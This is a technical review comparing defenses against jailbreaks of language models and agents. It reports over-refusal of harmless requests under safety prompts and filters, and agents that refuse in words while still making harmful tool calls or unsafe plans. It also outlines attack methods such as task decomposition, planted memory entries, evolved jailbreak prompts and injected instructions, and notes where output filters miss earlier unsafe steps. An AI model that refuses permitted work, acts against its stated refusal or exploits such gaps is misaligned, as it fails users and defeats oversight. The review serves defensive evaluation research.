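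Safety reminders, worked examples, fine-tuning and SafeDecoding mostly produced a safety shift. In query rewriting, the model describes the image or states the intention behind the request, then answers with that text in view. This mostly improved discrimination. Random changes to the image or wording did little, probably because the requests contained no fragile adversarial text to disrupt.

A model's answer to a multiple-choice question about refusing only partly predicts what it will do. Long and colleagues ranked defenses by these answers and by actual refusals of harmful requests, and found a correlation of only 0.59 between the two rankings. The models were generally stricter when classifying a request than when answering it.

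### What the models actually answered

Long and colleagues also let the models answer two sets of requests normally. MM-SafetyBench moves the harmful words from the text into the image, and the team added harmless requests to it from another collection. MOSSBench includes harmless requests that look alarming. The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5.

| Defense | MM-SafetyBench: harmful refused | Harmless answered | MOSSBench: harmful refused | Harmless answered |
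|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 98% | 14% | 97% |
| Reminder | 12% | 96% | 32% | 96% |
| Worked examples | 15% | 97% | 37% | 95% |
| Fine-tuning | 20% | 95% | 50% | 88% |
| Stating the intention | 7% | 98% | 20% | 99% |
| *Same effect combined* | | | | |
| Worked examples, fine-tuning | 60% | 90% | 65% | 77% |
| Worked examples, SafeDecoding | 38% | 96% | 55% | 87% |
| Describing the image, stating the intention | 9% | 97% | 20% | 98% |
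| *Different effects combined* | | | | |
| Stating the intention, reminder | 36% | 97% | 51% | 86% |
| Stating the intention, fine-tuning | 28% | 97% | 43% | 78% |

Query rewriting barely reduced usefulness for honest users, but it also added little safety. On the larger, 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, stating the intention lowered refusals of harmful MOSSBench requests from 30 to 26 percent. Describing the image first made that model slightly worse on both measures. The models' answers are therefore much weaker evidence than the multiple-choice test that rewriting helps models tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

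The reminder looks better than a pure shift. On MOSSBench it more than doubled refusals of harmful requests, while refusals of harmless requests rose only from about 7 to about 10 out of 240. Those counts are too small to show whether the model moved to a higher curve. The scoring also favored the reminder, because Long and colleagues counted refusals by looking for phrases such as "I am sorry", and their reminder told the model to use exactly those words.

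Long and colleagues conclude that combining defenses with the same effect amplifies that effect, while combining defenses with different effects gives a better balance of safety and usefulness. They call the first kind "inter-mechanism" and the second "intra-mechanism", names that are easy to mix up. The amplification is clear for safety shifts. With both worked examples and fine-tuning, the model refused 60 percent of the harmful MM-SafetyBench requests, three times as many as with fine-tuning alone. But it also left almost a quarter of the harmless MOSSBench requests unanswered.

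Combining defenses with different effects has no clear advantage. Pairing worked examples with SafeDecoding, which are both safety shifts, gave slightly better results on both MOSSBench measures than the best-balanced mixed pair, a reminder with stated intentions. The two pairs practically tied on MM-SafetyBench. Adding stated intentions to fine-tuning gave worse results on both MOSSBench measures than fine-tuning alone. An operator can't choose a good combination from these labels and has to test the whole system.

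### Does the account hold for text-only models?

Long and colleagues repeated the multiple-choice test on Llama-3.1-8B, a text-only model, and found the same pattern. The repeat test has the same weakness as the original, but two other studies support the finding about safety prompts.

Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, wrote 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions using the same verbs, such as how to capture a person and how to capture precious moments with a camera. They examined the internal states of eight chat models with 7 billion parameters. Without a safety prompt, the states for harmful and harmless questions were already largely separate. Adding a safety prompt did not separate them noticeably further, but it moved both toward the region where the models tended to refuse.

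The loss of usefulness depended on the model. With Llama 2's original safety prompt, the share of harmful questions that Orca-2 helped with fell from 54 to 2 percent, while its refusals of harmless ones rose only from 0 to 4 percent. Llama-2 helped with none of the harmful questions even without the prompt, so the prompt only raised its refusals of harmless ones, from 4 to 21 percent. Making a model refuse more readily can improve safety with little loss of usefulness if the model recognizes harmful requests but seldom refuses them, and if few harmless requests are close to its threshold for refusal. However, these were plain questions, and a jailbreak may hide harm that the model would otherwise recognize.

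*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) reports a much larger test, with 72 system prompts and 13 models. The prompts covered eight priorities, including answering, refusing and asking for clarification. The criterion averaged 0.30 for prompts that put refusal first and 0.55 for those that put answering first, and it was lower with refusal first on all 13 models. For a model with a d′ of 2.4, about the average, switching from answering first to refusal first would raise refusals of harmful requests from 74 to 82 percent and of harmless ones from 4 to 7 percent.

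The priority in the prompt also affected d′, but much less and not consistently across models. The choice of model mattered far more, with d′ ranging from about 1.0 to 3.0 among the ten models that answered all 850 requests. The other three, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, answered at most 30 requests each, so their individual scores are unreliable.

Gupta and Tanwisuth counted only outright refusals. If a prompt led a model to answer a harmful request with a safe alternative or a question, they counted that as a failure to refuse, so their test may have missed some real improvements. They also left the condition without a system prompt out of their statistical tests, which means the main results compare prompts with one another.

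### Can better wording improve discrimination?

Gupta and Tanwisuth tested prompts at three levels of precision. Vague prompts only named a priority, explicit ones said when it applied, and the most detailed ones also said what to do in doubtful cases. More precise prompts made the models refuse more (the average criterion fell from 0.51 to 0.44 to 0.36) without making them reliably better at choosing what to refuse (d′ was 2.36, 2.35 and 2.41). Some of the most detailed prompts even warned against refusing harmless requests, though the averages don't isolate the effect of that warning.

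In *PsychoSafe*, Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026) wrote a long prompt instructing the model to make its refusals supportive and refer people in crisis to help. They also instructed it to treat educational questions as ordinary ones and to judge intent from context, but its refusals of harmless XSTest prompts still nearly doubled.

In *The Safety Operator*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2026) studied a single sentence telling a small model to be helpful, honest and harmless and to refuse dangerous requests. They then ran an automated search for text to add to it, rewarding text that strengthened the sentence's influence on the model's internal states for harmful requests and weakened it for harmless ones. The last column below shows d′, calculated here from the figures in both papers.

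| Model and prompt | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, "You are a helpful assistant" | 63% | 12% | 1.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, PsychoSafe prompt | 79% | 24% | 1.5 |
| Gemma 3 1B, no safety text | 73% | 12% | 1.8 |
| Gemma 3 1B, one safety sentence | 86% | 20% | 1.9 |
| The same sentence and more text written by people | 90% | 26% | 1.9 |
| The same sentence and text found by search | 89% | 16% | 2.2 |

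The prompts written by people moved both models along nearly the same curve. The text found by search did better on both measures than the safety sentence alone, so a prompt's wording can improve discrimination at least a little. But that result is the strongest of several candidates, on one small model and 100 pairs of plain requests. The text was also not ordinary prose. A search that favored readable English reduced successful harmful requests by 3 points, with no clear change in over-refusal. Results varied on other sets of requests, so an operator would have to test any such text on its own traffic.

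Prompts that ask the model to think first might help it use its knowledge better. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) proposes telling the model to explain a request step by step before answering it. This resembles stating the request's intention, which had mixed results on LLaVA-1.5.

### What can move a model to a higher curve

Models often seem to already have the information they need to make better decisions about what to refuse. *HARC* (2026) describes separate internal directions for recognizing harm and for refusing. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) found that harmful requests and wrongly refused harmless ones were distinguishable in the middle layers of Llama-2-13B-Chat.

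When a model wrongly refuses, words that would begin a helpful answer are still among its candidates for the next token. The method in *Please refuse to answer me!* (Qi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compares the model's token probabilities during decoding with and without an extreme safety prompt, then uses the difference to make a refusal more or less likely. On average over five test sets, it cut refusals of harmless requests by 10.35 percent and raised refusals of malicious ones by 0.13 percent. Like SafeDecoding, it needs access to token probabilities.

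Long and colleagues classed fine-tuning as a safety shift, but the USEBench figures for Vicuna suggest it has more than one effect. Without a defense, d′, which here measures how well the model separates jailbreak prompts from plain harmless requests, was about 1.1. It fell to 0.7 with either Self-Reminder or ICD and rose to 2.0 with SafeUnlearn, which uses fine-tuning. Because only the jailbreak prompts were disguised, these values reflect resistance to disguise as well as recognition of harm.

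Training can also teach a model to refuse for the wrong reasons. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces over-refusal to harmless wording in harmful training examples, which the model learns to treat as a reason to refuse. Over-refusal also depends on what else is in the training data. When Long and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller LLaVA-1.5 on a dataset that emphasizes refusals, it refused all the harmful MM-SafetyBench requests but answered only 9 percent of the harmless ones. Mixing in 5,000 ordinary examples raised that to 43 percent, and the model still refused 97 percent of the harmful requests.

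Barmina and colleagues' fine-tuned model refused 4 percent of harmless XSTest prompts, compared with 13 percent for the original model, but its refusals of harmful prompts also fell, from 59 to 17 percent. It refused every harmful request on another test. Different judges scored the two tests, and the XSTest judge may not have recognized the model's supportive replies as refusals.

A developer's training can also change either how readily a model acts or how well it distinguishes cases where it should act from cases where it shouldn't, which d′ measures. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested whether agents hold back when they should. It found that a newer DeepSeek model acted more readily than an older one with almost no change in d′, while d′ rose from 1.37 for GPT-5.4 to 1.78 for GPT-5.5.

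Long and colleagues left out separate filters. Adjusting a filter's threshold trades safety against usefulness, as with any other threshold, but a filter can also use a second model's judgment or new information, such as the finished answer.

A safety prompt usually doesn't help a model tell harmful requests from harmless ones, so the usefulness lost depends on how many harmless requests are close to the model's threshold for refusing. An operator can check whether the prompt only shifts this threshold by measuring refusal rates on harmful and harmless requests, with and without the prompt, and calculating d′, a measure of how well the model separates the two. If d′ stays the same, the prompt has only made the model more cautious. That may still be worthwhile for a model that refuses too little.

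## Defenses tested inside an agent with tools

Most of the comparisons so far tested chatbots, which read a request and write an answer. An agent also plans, runs searches and other tools, and saves notes to a memory it can consult later. Mia and colleagues added 16 inference-time defenses to one such agent, one at a time, and compared each defended version with the undefended agent.

Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model from Qwen, always chose the tools. Either the same model or Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct then wrote the final answer. The experiment had three parts:

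- XSTest's 250 harmless and 200 plainly harmful prompts, with both answering models. This part measured refusals, answer quality, time and tokens.
- The first 50 harmful goals from AdvBench, each combined with nine jailbreak attacks. Mia and colleagues report these results for Llama only.
- Harmful requests from AgentHarm, a benchmark for agents, with three attacks, again on Llama. Here they also checked the agent's plans, memory and tool use.

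GPT-5-mini judged the answers, and people checked the jailbreak results by hand.

The 16 defenses include safety prompts, filters, input perturbation and changes to decoding. None retrains the target model, although SafeDecoding and SafeProbing each train a helper copy of it. The experiment therefore doesn't compare prompts with fine-tuning the target model. It tested two small models, and the results may not hold for frontier models.

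### The same reminder on two models

The table shows how the prompt-based defenses affected responses to XSTest's harmless prompts. Judged utility is the average of the judge's scores for relevance, quality and helpfulness. Partial refusals count as refusals.

| Defense | Refused, Qwen | Judged utility, Qwen | Refused, Llama | Judged utility, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 76.4% | 8.0% | 76.0% |
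| Self-Reminder | 4.8% | 81.6% | 22.0% | 75.3% |
| ICD | 7.6% | 72.9% | 7.2% | 76.5% |
| Goal prioritization | 7.2% | 69.6% | 17.6% | 63.2% |
| RPO | 16.0% | 64.3% | 57.2% | 52.7% |

On Qwen, Self-Reminder led to only six more refusals among the 250 harmless prompts, and it had the highest judged utility of any configuration. On Llama, it led to 35 more refusals. Undefended Llama refused more than three times as many harmless prompts as undefended Qwen, so more of them were probably close to Llama's threshold for refusing, where added caution causes the most extra refusals.

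The gain on Qwen came from quality and helpfulness, which rose by seven and eight points respectively, while relevance stayed the same. Every harmless prompt in XSTest sounds alarming, so the judge may have scored answers higher when they included a warning. The same gain is unlikely on ordinary requests, since Self-Reminder lowered the win rate in Luo and Han's main test, which used everyday instructions.

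Judged utility on Llama fell by less than a point even though refusals nearly tripled. The judge gave flat refusals no credit, since Prompt Guard scored zero after refusing every harmless prompt in this test. If all 35 extra refusals had been flat ones, utility would have dropped by about ten points, so either many were partial answers or the reminder improved the remaining answers. An operator who checked only the utility score would have missed the extra refusals, though the refusal count alone might have exaggerated the loss of usefulness.

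On Llama, ICD reduced usefulness less than the reminder did, and its effect on harmless prompts was too small to distinguish from chance. On Qwen, it reduced usefulness modestly by both measures. The loss also varied between models in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the paper that introduced SafeProbing. Adding ICD lowered accuracy on math problems from 81 to 77 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and from 49 to 36 percent for Mistral-7B.

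The safety gained from a prompt varies just as much when the model has tools. In *AgentHarm*, Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues (2024) told three agents to refuse malicious or illegal activity and to give that instruction priority. With no jailbreak, the instruction raised GPT-4o's refusals of harmful tasks from 49 to 83 percent and Mistral Large 2's from 1 to 33 percent. With a jailbreak template, it raised GPT-4o's refusals from 14 to 89 percent, but Mistral refused nothing with or without it. The researchers tuned the template without the instruction, so a template written to defeat the instruction might work better against GPT-4o.

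Defenses other than prompts also reduce usefulness by different amounts on different models. With erase-and-check, 2.8 percent of the harmless prompts were refused on Qwen and 46.8 percent on Llama. A vendor's figure for lost usefulness on one model is therefore a weak guide to the loss on another, whatever the kind of defense.

### Why the undefended agent ranks near the top

Mia and colleagues combined their XSTest results into an overall score out of 100:

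security = ⅓ [(1 − ASR) + accuracy + (1 − over-refusal rate)],

overall = ⅓ (security + utility + efficiency).

Accuracy is the share of all 450 prompts that the agent handled correctly, and efficiency combines response time with the number of tokens. The formula first rescales each measure, as in the guardrail leaderboard.

| Place | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Self-Reminder, 86.8 | Self-evaluation, 97.1 |
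| 2 | SafeProbing, 85.0 | No defense, 96.5 |
| 3 | No defense and SafeDecoding, 84.5 | ICD and SafeProbing, 96.2 |

Mia and colleagues conclude that the models' own safety training already provides substantial protection. This holds for the requests behind this ranking, which were plain ones with no jailbreak. The undefended agents gave harmful answers to only 3.7 percent of them on Qwen (about seven answers) and 2.5 percent on Llama (about five), so a defense had almost nothing to improve. By our calculation from the published figures, a defense that stopped all of Llama's remaining harmful answers without reducing usefulness would raise the overall score by only 1.4 points.

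The ranking excludes the nine jailbreaks, which succeeded against the undefended Llama agent 34 percent of the time on average. If the formula used each agent's value for this average instead of its plain-request ASR, the undefended agent would fall from second place to seventh and SafeProbing would move to first.

The rest of the formula also favors using no defense, because an undefended agent has no extra step to slow it down and no extra reason to refuse. Even the security score partly reflects how often the agent answers harmless requests. It is based on accuracy over 450 prompts, and 250 of them are harmless, so they account for a little over half of the score before rescaling.

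SafeDecoding tied for third place on Qwen because it was fast and used few tokens. It answered in 32 seconds, compared with 72 with no defense, and used about a quarter of the tokens. But it also let through slightly more harmful answers than no defense, refused 15.6 percent of harmless prompts instead of 2.4, and lowered judged utility from 76 to 57 percent. Most of the tokens it saved were the model's reasoning, so it may have been fast because it cut short the thinking that made the answers good.

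Self-Reminder ranks first on Qwen, but its total and reasoning token counts match those for self-evaluation to the second decimal place, which looks like a copying error. Its lead over SafeProbing is under two points, and correcting the counts could narrow or widen it.

### The comparison with jailbreaks put back in

Mia and colleagues report both jailbreak success and over-refusal for Llama, so we can build the Pareto front that their ranking leaves out. Unlike the front in CASCADE, it takes both figures from the same target model. We derived the last two columns below ourselves. As in the previous section, d′ measures discrimination, here between jailbreaks and plain harmless requests.

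| Defense | Average jailbreak ASR | Over-refusal rate | d′ | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 8.0% | 1.8 | Dominated |
| ICD | 20.2% | 7.2% | 2.3 | Dominated |
| Self-evaluation | 17.8% | 5.2% | 2.5 | On the front |
| SafeDecoding | 17.6% | 6.4% | 2.5 | Dominated |
| Self-Reminder | 6.4% | 22.0% | 2.3 | Dominated |
| Goal prioritization | 6.2% | 17.6% | 2.5 | Dominated |
| SafeProbing | 5.1% | 6.4% | 3.2 | On the front |
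| Aligner | 4.2% | 16.4% | 2.7 | On the front |
| Paraphrasing | 0.7% | 33.2% | 2.9 | On the front |

SafeProbing by itself dominates every dominated row in the table. Of the eight configurations not shown, only Prompt Guard is on the front, because it let no attack through. Dominance can't rule out a useless defense that scores well enough on one measure.

Some of these rankings rest on small differences. Out of 450 attempts (nine attacks on each of 50 goals), 23 succeeded against SafeProbing and 29 against Self-Reminder, so the two are about equally safe here. But SafeProbing refused 16 harmless prompts, while Self-Reminder refused 55. SafeProbing and self-evaluation refused nearly the same number but differed a lot in safety. Paraphrasing stopped three more of the 450 attempts than SafeProbing did, but it refused a third of XSTest's harmless prompts. Unless that tradeoff is worthwhile,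 an operator of this particular agent would have little reason to choose a defense other than SafeProbing.

Self-Reminder did far better here than in CASCADE. It cut average jailbreak success by about 81 percent, close to the 91 percent that Xu and colleagues found on an earlier Llama model and far above the 18 percent that Luo and Han found on Vicuna and GPT-3.5. Its d′ was also higher than the undefended agent's, so on this model the reminder helped the agent separate attacks from honest requests as well as refuse more often. ICD had the same d′ to one decimal place, so by that measure the two prompts separated attacks from honest requests equally well, but the reminder made the agent refuse more often than ICD did.

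The choice of utility measure again changes which defenses are on the Pareto front. If judged utility replaces the over-refusal rate, Self-Reminder is on the front because every defense at least as safe has lower utility. However, its lead over SafeProbing, 75.3 to 74.6, is too small to show which has higher utility. Aligner drops off the front, with a utility of only 45 percent. It rewrites answers, and the judge evidently gave the rewritten answers low scores even when they weren't refusals.

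The average combines widely different results for individual attacks. AutoDAN, an automated search for fluent jailbreak prompts, succeeded on 76 percent of goals with no defense, 66 percent with ICD and 20 percent with the reminder. GCG never worked on undefended Llama, and another attack worked once, so two of the nine attacks add almost nothing to the comparison. The front describes how these defenses fared against known attacks, and Mia and colleagues list attackers who adapt to a defense among the problems that still need study.

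### How SafeProbing checks an answer

Jailbroken models sometimes finish a harmful answer and then add a disclaimer. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has some information about the harm while it is still writing. Their method, SafeProbing, extracts that information early.

1. The target model writes its answer as usual.
2. At a random fifth of the tokens, the system takes the text so far and adds the words "Note that this is".
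3. A lightly fine-tuned copy of the model calculates how probable the words "illegal and unethical" would be as the continuation.
4. If they are probable enough, the system stops the answer and returns a fixed refusal.

The score is the average surprise of those last words,

L = −(1/n) Σ_i log P(w_i | text so far, "Note that this is", w_1, ..., w_{i−1}),

where w_1 to w_n are the tokens of "illegal and unethical". A low L means that the copy finds the disclaimer natural, and the system refuses when L falls below 2. Since the original model writes the answer, the training can't make its prose worse. The training isn't essential either. On Qwen2.5-7B, the original model's own probabilities stopped 90 percent of attempts with three attacks, compared with 93 percent for the trained copy.

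The timing of the checks matters more. When Zhao and colleagues checked only the finished answer on the same model, the system stopped 29 percent of one attack's attempts, compared with 96 percent when it checked during writing.

The over-refusal rates reported by SafeProbing's developers agree with Mia and colleagues' independent test, though developers' figures for their own methods generally deserve some suspicion. SafeProbing refused 18 of XSTest's harmless prompts (7 percent) on Qwen2.5-7B and 11 (4 percent) on Mistral-7B. In the agent, the rates were 7.6 percent on Qwen and 6.4 percent on Llama.

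Both papers also tested RA-LLM, under the name Robust Aligned. It had the lowest attack success of the 29 defenses in TeleAI-Safety, which didn't measure refusals. Zhao and colleagues found that it refused 165 of the 250 harmless prompts on one model and 193 on the other. In Mia and colleagues' agent, it refused all of them. That many refusals would make it unusable in practice, at least as these two teams set it up.

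### Safe answers after unsafe steps

The scores so far cover only the agent's final answer, but an agent can do harm with its tools before it writes one. AgentHarm tests for this with 110 basic harmful tasks, each of which requires two to eight tools. One task is to find a forger on the dark web and email an order for a fake passport. The tools are simulated, and fixed rules check most of what the agent did, such as whether it sent the email to the right address.

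Mia and colleagues attacked their agent in three ways. TRACE breaks a harmful task into parts and mainly affects the agent's planning. MINJA plants malicious entries in its memory. AgenticRed automatically evolves jailbreak prompts. Each pair of figures below gives the share of harmful final answers, then the share of unsafe plans or, for MINJA, unsafe memory entries.

| Defense | TRACE: answers / plans | MINJA: answers / memory | AgenticRed: answers / plans |
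|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12% / 91% | 17% / 93% | 25% / 35% |
| Self-Reminder | 12% / 89% | 6% / 94% | 19% / 36% |
| ICD | 15% / 93% | 13% / 91% | 19% / 30% |
| Erase-and-check | 2% / 90% | 6% / 91% | 8% / 29% |
| Self-evaluation | 0% / 94% | 0% / 96% | 0% / 26% |

Self-evaluation, the only output filter in this part, let through no harmful answers, but 94 percent of the agent's plans were unsafe under TRACE and 96 percent of its memory entries were unsafe under MINJA. Measuring only final answers would have made the agent look perfectly safe.

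This result follows almost directly from the filter's position. The filter reads the answer after the agent has planned, searched and saved its notes, so a refusal can't undo those steps, including any that send an email or move money. Planted memory entries are a further problem because they persist. The agent retrieved them in every MINJA condition, and the filter would have to catch their effects each time.

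The safety prompts Self-Reminder and ICD did no better with the early steps, leaving unsafe plans and memory within a few percentage points of the undefended rates. Under TRACE, they didn't reduce harmful answers either. The published rates fit a sample of 52 requests, so one answer would be worth about two percentage points. ICD's apparent increase in harmful answers under TRACE is therefore two answers and probably chance, but the gap between zero harmful answers and 94 percent unsafe plans is far too large to be chance.

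The definition of an unsafe step is less clear. With no attack, the judge marked 94 percent of the agent's search queries as unsafe but only 26 percent of its plans. An agent that copies a harmful request into a search box may have acted unwisely, but it hasn't yet hurt anyone. The step figures show how much activity a check on the answer misses, but they are a poor estimate of how much damage would follow.

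The final-answer figures may also understate the harm from real tool use, because Mia and colleagues used AgentHarm's chat version, whose requests need no tools. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that models usually refuse these requests more often than the matching agent tasks. GPT-4o refused 73 percent of the chat requests but 50 percent of the agent tasks.

Attacks also increased the delay from the filter. On XSTest, self-evaluation added less than a second per response with either model, but it raised the average time from 122 to 503 seconds under TRACE and from 33 to 104 seconds under MINJA. The ranking's efficiency score comes from the XSTest figures, so it doesn't reflect the delay for an agent under attack.

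### Refusing in words and acting anyway

Models with no added defense showed the same gap between text and action in other experiments. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) compared models' behavior on 2,304 prompts in chat and with a tool available. In some cases, they made an unsafe call for 66 percent of the requests they had refused in chat. The internal signal behind chat refusals was weaker during tool selection in four of the five models. Restoring it reversed only a minority of the unsafe calls in four models, which is discouraging for defenses that work by making a model more inclined to refuse.

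A model can refuse a request in writing and still make a harmful tool call in the same turn. In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), 33.6 percent of harmful tool calls by open-weight models came with a genuine written refusal. A judge reading only the text would have scored those turns as safe. The paper also reports a small trial of fine-tuning on written refusals, with no tool calls in the training data. For some models, this reduced harmful calls and left the tested harmless behavior intact. Each setup had only one training run, but the results suggest that fine-tuning might prevent harmful steps that a filter on the final answer can't.

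*RAIL Guard* (2026) reports a somewhat different pattern, in which agents made unsafe calls 10.6 percent of the time without pretending to refuse. For most of the models tested, though, safety in text was again a poor predictor of safety in tool calls.

Measures of an agent's usefulness need a similar correction. Mia and colleagues measured usefulness on XSTest questions, which an ordinary chatbot could answer, so their utility score doesn't show whether a defended agent can still finish a task. AgentHarm could test this, because it pairs every harmful task with a harmless one that uses similar tools. For example, it pairs ordering a fake passport with emailing a consulate about a lost passport. If a defense interrupted the agent halfway through the consulate task, the agent might still write a polite, relevant final message without having sent the email.

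The loss of usefulness varies widely among studies that count finished tasks. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) tested an existing agent filter, TS-Guard, against two kinds of attack that insert hostile instructions into an agent's work. The filter kept attack success low by refusing 89 and 95 percent of the time, respectively, and the agent completed 1.3 and 0.6 percent of its tasks. The paper attributes this to filters that block a partly unsafe plan instead of helping the agent repair it.

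In *RAIL Guard*, agents received feedback on their tool calls and could revise their plans. The share of safe behavior rose from 89.4 to 92.9 percent, a modest gain that removed about a third of the unsafe calls. Task completion stayed between 34 and 38 percent, with no measurable loss from the feedback. None of the 31 revisions switched to a different unsafe call, but that is a small sample. Because the completion rate was already low, a test on agents that usually succeed would better show whether the feedback hinders them.

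## Why studies rank the same defense differently

Self-Reminder cut jailbreak success by about 81 percent in the agent that Mia and colleagues tested, but by only 18 percent in CASCADE, the staged experiment by Luo and Han. Results for Prompt Guard and SmoothLLM conflict even more sharply. The published figures rule out some explanations for these conflicts and make others likely.

### Self-Reminder: 18 percent or 81 percent

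The two studies average their results differently, but this barely affects the comparison. CASCADE averages the relative reductions for each attack, while the agent study's 81 percent comes from comparing average success rates with and without the reminder. Swapping the formulas leaves CASCADE's result at 18 percent and raises the agent study's to 85 percent.

Query budgets explain more of the disagreement between studies. Luo and Han counted a goal as broken if any try within the budget worked, which can hide a defense's effect when the budget is large. On Vicuna, one run of the SequentialBreak attack, which tries three variants once each, succeeded on 52 percent of goals without the reminder and 31 percent with it. Over the full budget of 12 runs, the reminder lowered success only from 100 to 96 percent. Repetition alone would produce a result close to this, since an attack that works 31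 percent of the time has a 99 percent chance of working at least once in 12 independent runs.

Counting single runs for all five attacks raises the reminder's average reduction only from 18 to 29 percent, which closes about 11 points of a 63-point gap.

Differences in the target model are a more likely explanation for the different rankings. The table lists the Self-Reminder results from the studies covered so far and gives each reduction as a share of the rate without the defense.

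| Target model | Study | Reduction in attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | Luo and Han | 10% |
| Vicuna | Xie and colleagues | 20% |
| Vicuna | Mai and colleagues | 36% |
| Vicuna | Chen and colleagues | 55% |
| ChatGPT or GPT-3.5 | Luo and Han | 26% |
| ChatGPT or GPT-3.5 | Zhang, Yang and colleagues | 58% |
| ChatGPT or GPT-3.5 | Xie and colleagues | 72% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | Mai and colleagues | 30% |
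| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | Xu and colleagues | 31% |
| Llama 3 or 3.1, 8B | Mia and colleagues | 81% |
| Llama 3 or 3.1, 8B | Xu and colleagues | 91% |

Both results on Llama are higher than all nine results on the other models. Xu and colleagues also used the same 13 attacks on Mistral and Llama and found a 60-point gap between them, nearly as large as the whole disagreement between studies. Changing the model can therefore produce a disagreement of this size without any difference in budgets or attacks.

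Differences in the attacks probably also explain some of the disagreement between studies. Reductions in attack success on Vicuna range from 10 to 55 percent, and those on ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 vary just as much. Luo and Han kept only attacks that did well against undefended models, and on Vicuna and GPT-3.5 these succeeded on 96 percent of the goals. The agent study used a different set of nine attacks, which averaged 34 percent, and two of them hardly ever worked. The attack alone can make a large difference. Alotaibi and Ahmed's safety prompt for Vicuna had no effect on their automated search but cut the success of their rewriting attack by about two-thirds.

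The Llama results are therefore a better guide than CASCADE's 18 percent for an operator with a well-trained model, but the operator can expect less protection against an attacker who can retry many times.

### Prompt Guard: almost free or useless

In CASCADE, Prompt Guard lowered utility by 0.8 percent, the smallest loss of any defense, but in the agent study it refused all 250 of XSTest's harmless prompts. The CASCADE figure comes from AlpacaEval's everyday instructions, so the choice of test might seem to explain the difference.

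Luo and Han tested Prompt Guard on XSTest only in combination with WildGuard, rejecting a prompt if either filter flagged it. The pair rejected three of the 250 harmless prompts, so Prompt Guard can't have rejected more than three.

The version of Prompt Guard doesn't fully explain the conflict either. Luo and Han used Prompt Guard 2, while Wang and colleagues used the original in their comparison of filters. Judging from its leaderboard score, the original flagged roughly 2 to 5 percent of OR-Bench's harmless prompts. Neither version necessarily blocks everything, so the conflict more likely comes from how the agent study set up the filter.

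One likely cause is the choice of labels. The original Prompt Guard sorts text into three classes: benign, jailbreak and injection. The injection class is for instructions hidden in material such as a web page. An ordinary request is also an instruction, so the model can easily label it an injection. A system that blocks everything not labeled benign will then block many honest users. Prompt Guard 2 avoids this problem by having only two classes, benign and malicious. A threshold close to zero would have the same effect. Accidentally swapping "benign" and "malicious" would not explain the result, because it would have let attacks through, and the system blocked them all.

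Xin and colleagues' version of Prompt Guard also flagged every harmless request, so two teams independently had this problem. A developer can detect it in a minute by sending the filter a greeting and a request for a recipe.

### SmoothLLM: one attack reverses the result

Chao and colleagues found that SmoothLLM lowered the success of all four JailbreakBench attacks on Vicuna-13B, from 82 to 50 percent on average. But in Wang and colleagues' benchmark, adding SmoothLLM to Llama-3 raised average attack success from 23.7 to 30.3 percent, the worst result of 13 filter configurations.

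Nearly all of the difference comes from ActorAttack, the conversational attack whose success rate rose from 23 to 89 percent with SmoothLLM. The table shows the averages with and without ActorAttack.

| Model | Attacks counted | No defense | SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | All nine | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | Without ActorAttack | 23.8% | 23.0% |
| Vicuna-13B | All nine | 62.3% | 53.7% |
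| Vicuna-13B | Without ActorAttack | 67.1% | 49.4% |

Both studies used the same version of Vicuna-13B, and their results on it mostly agree. SmoothLLM helped in both, most of all against the suffix attack GCG, whose success rate fell from 80 to 4 percent in one study and from 89 to 14 percent in the other. On Llama-3, SmoothLLM had almost no effect on the other eight attacks combined.

The ActorAttack figure may be a scoring error. For most attacks on Llama-3, many prompts got past SmoothLLM without producing a harmful answer. For ActorAttack, the success rate and the pass rate are identical, at 89.3 percent on Llama-3 and 87.7 percent on Vicuna, as if every conversation that got through had earned the highest harmfulness score. Without a defense, fewer than a quarter of conversations earned that score. If the same share held for the conversations that passed SmoothLLM, ActorAttack would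 have succeeded about 20 percent of the time on Llama-3, and the average attack success rate against SmoothLLM would be 22.7 percent, slightly lower than with no defense. Another SmoothLLM entry is impossible under the paper's definitions, because X-Teaming is listed as succeeding on 98 percent of goals on Vicuna although only 97 percent of its attempts passed.

The results for TAP, the rewriting attack, raise a similar doubt. Its success rate on Vicuna was 53 percent with no defense, 84 percent with SmoothLLM, and 83 percent with a perplexity filter that let every TAP prompt through. A filter that blocks nothing can't help an attacker, so the undefended figure is probably too low, and SmoothLLM may not have helped the attack either. TAP writes new prompts in every run, which may account for some of the variation.

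SmoothLLM may still make models less safe in some settings. In the agent study, it lowered average jailbreak success from 34 to 20 percent, but harmful answers to plain requests rose from 2.5 to 8 percent on Llama and from 3.7 to 11.5 percent on Qwen. Its random changes to a request might garble the words that would have made the model refuse. That would be a reason not to use SmoothLLM on models that already refuse plain harmful requests, even if it blocks suffix attacks.

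### When two attack success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues say that comparing attack success rates requires comparable quantities and accurate estimates. These two conditions help to sort the three conflicts. The Self-Reminder figures fail the first condition. One study estimated the chance of breaking Vicuna or GPT-3.5 at least once within a generous budget, and the other estimated the success of different attacks on Llama, so both figures could be exactly right.

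SmoothLLM's result for ActorAttack appears to fail the second condition because the measurement is doubtful, although the quantity being measured is clear enough. Prompt Guard's problem arises before either condition applies, because the two studies tested filters that behaved so differently that they had little in common except the name.

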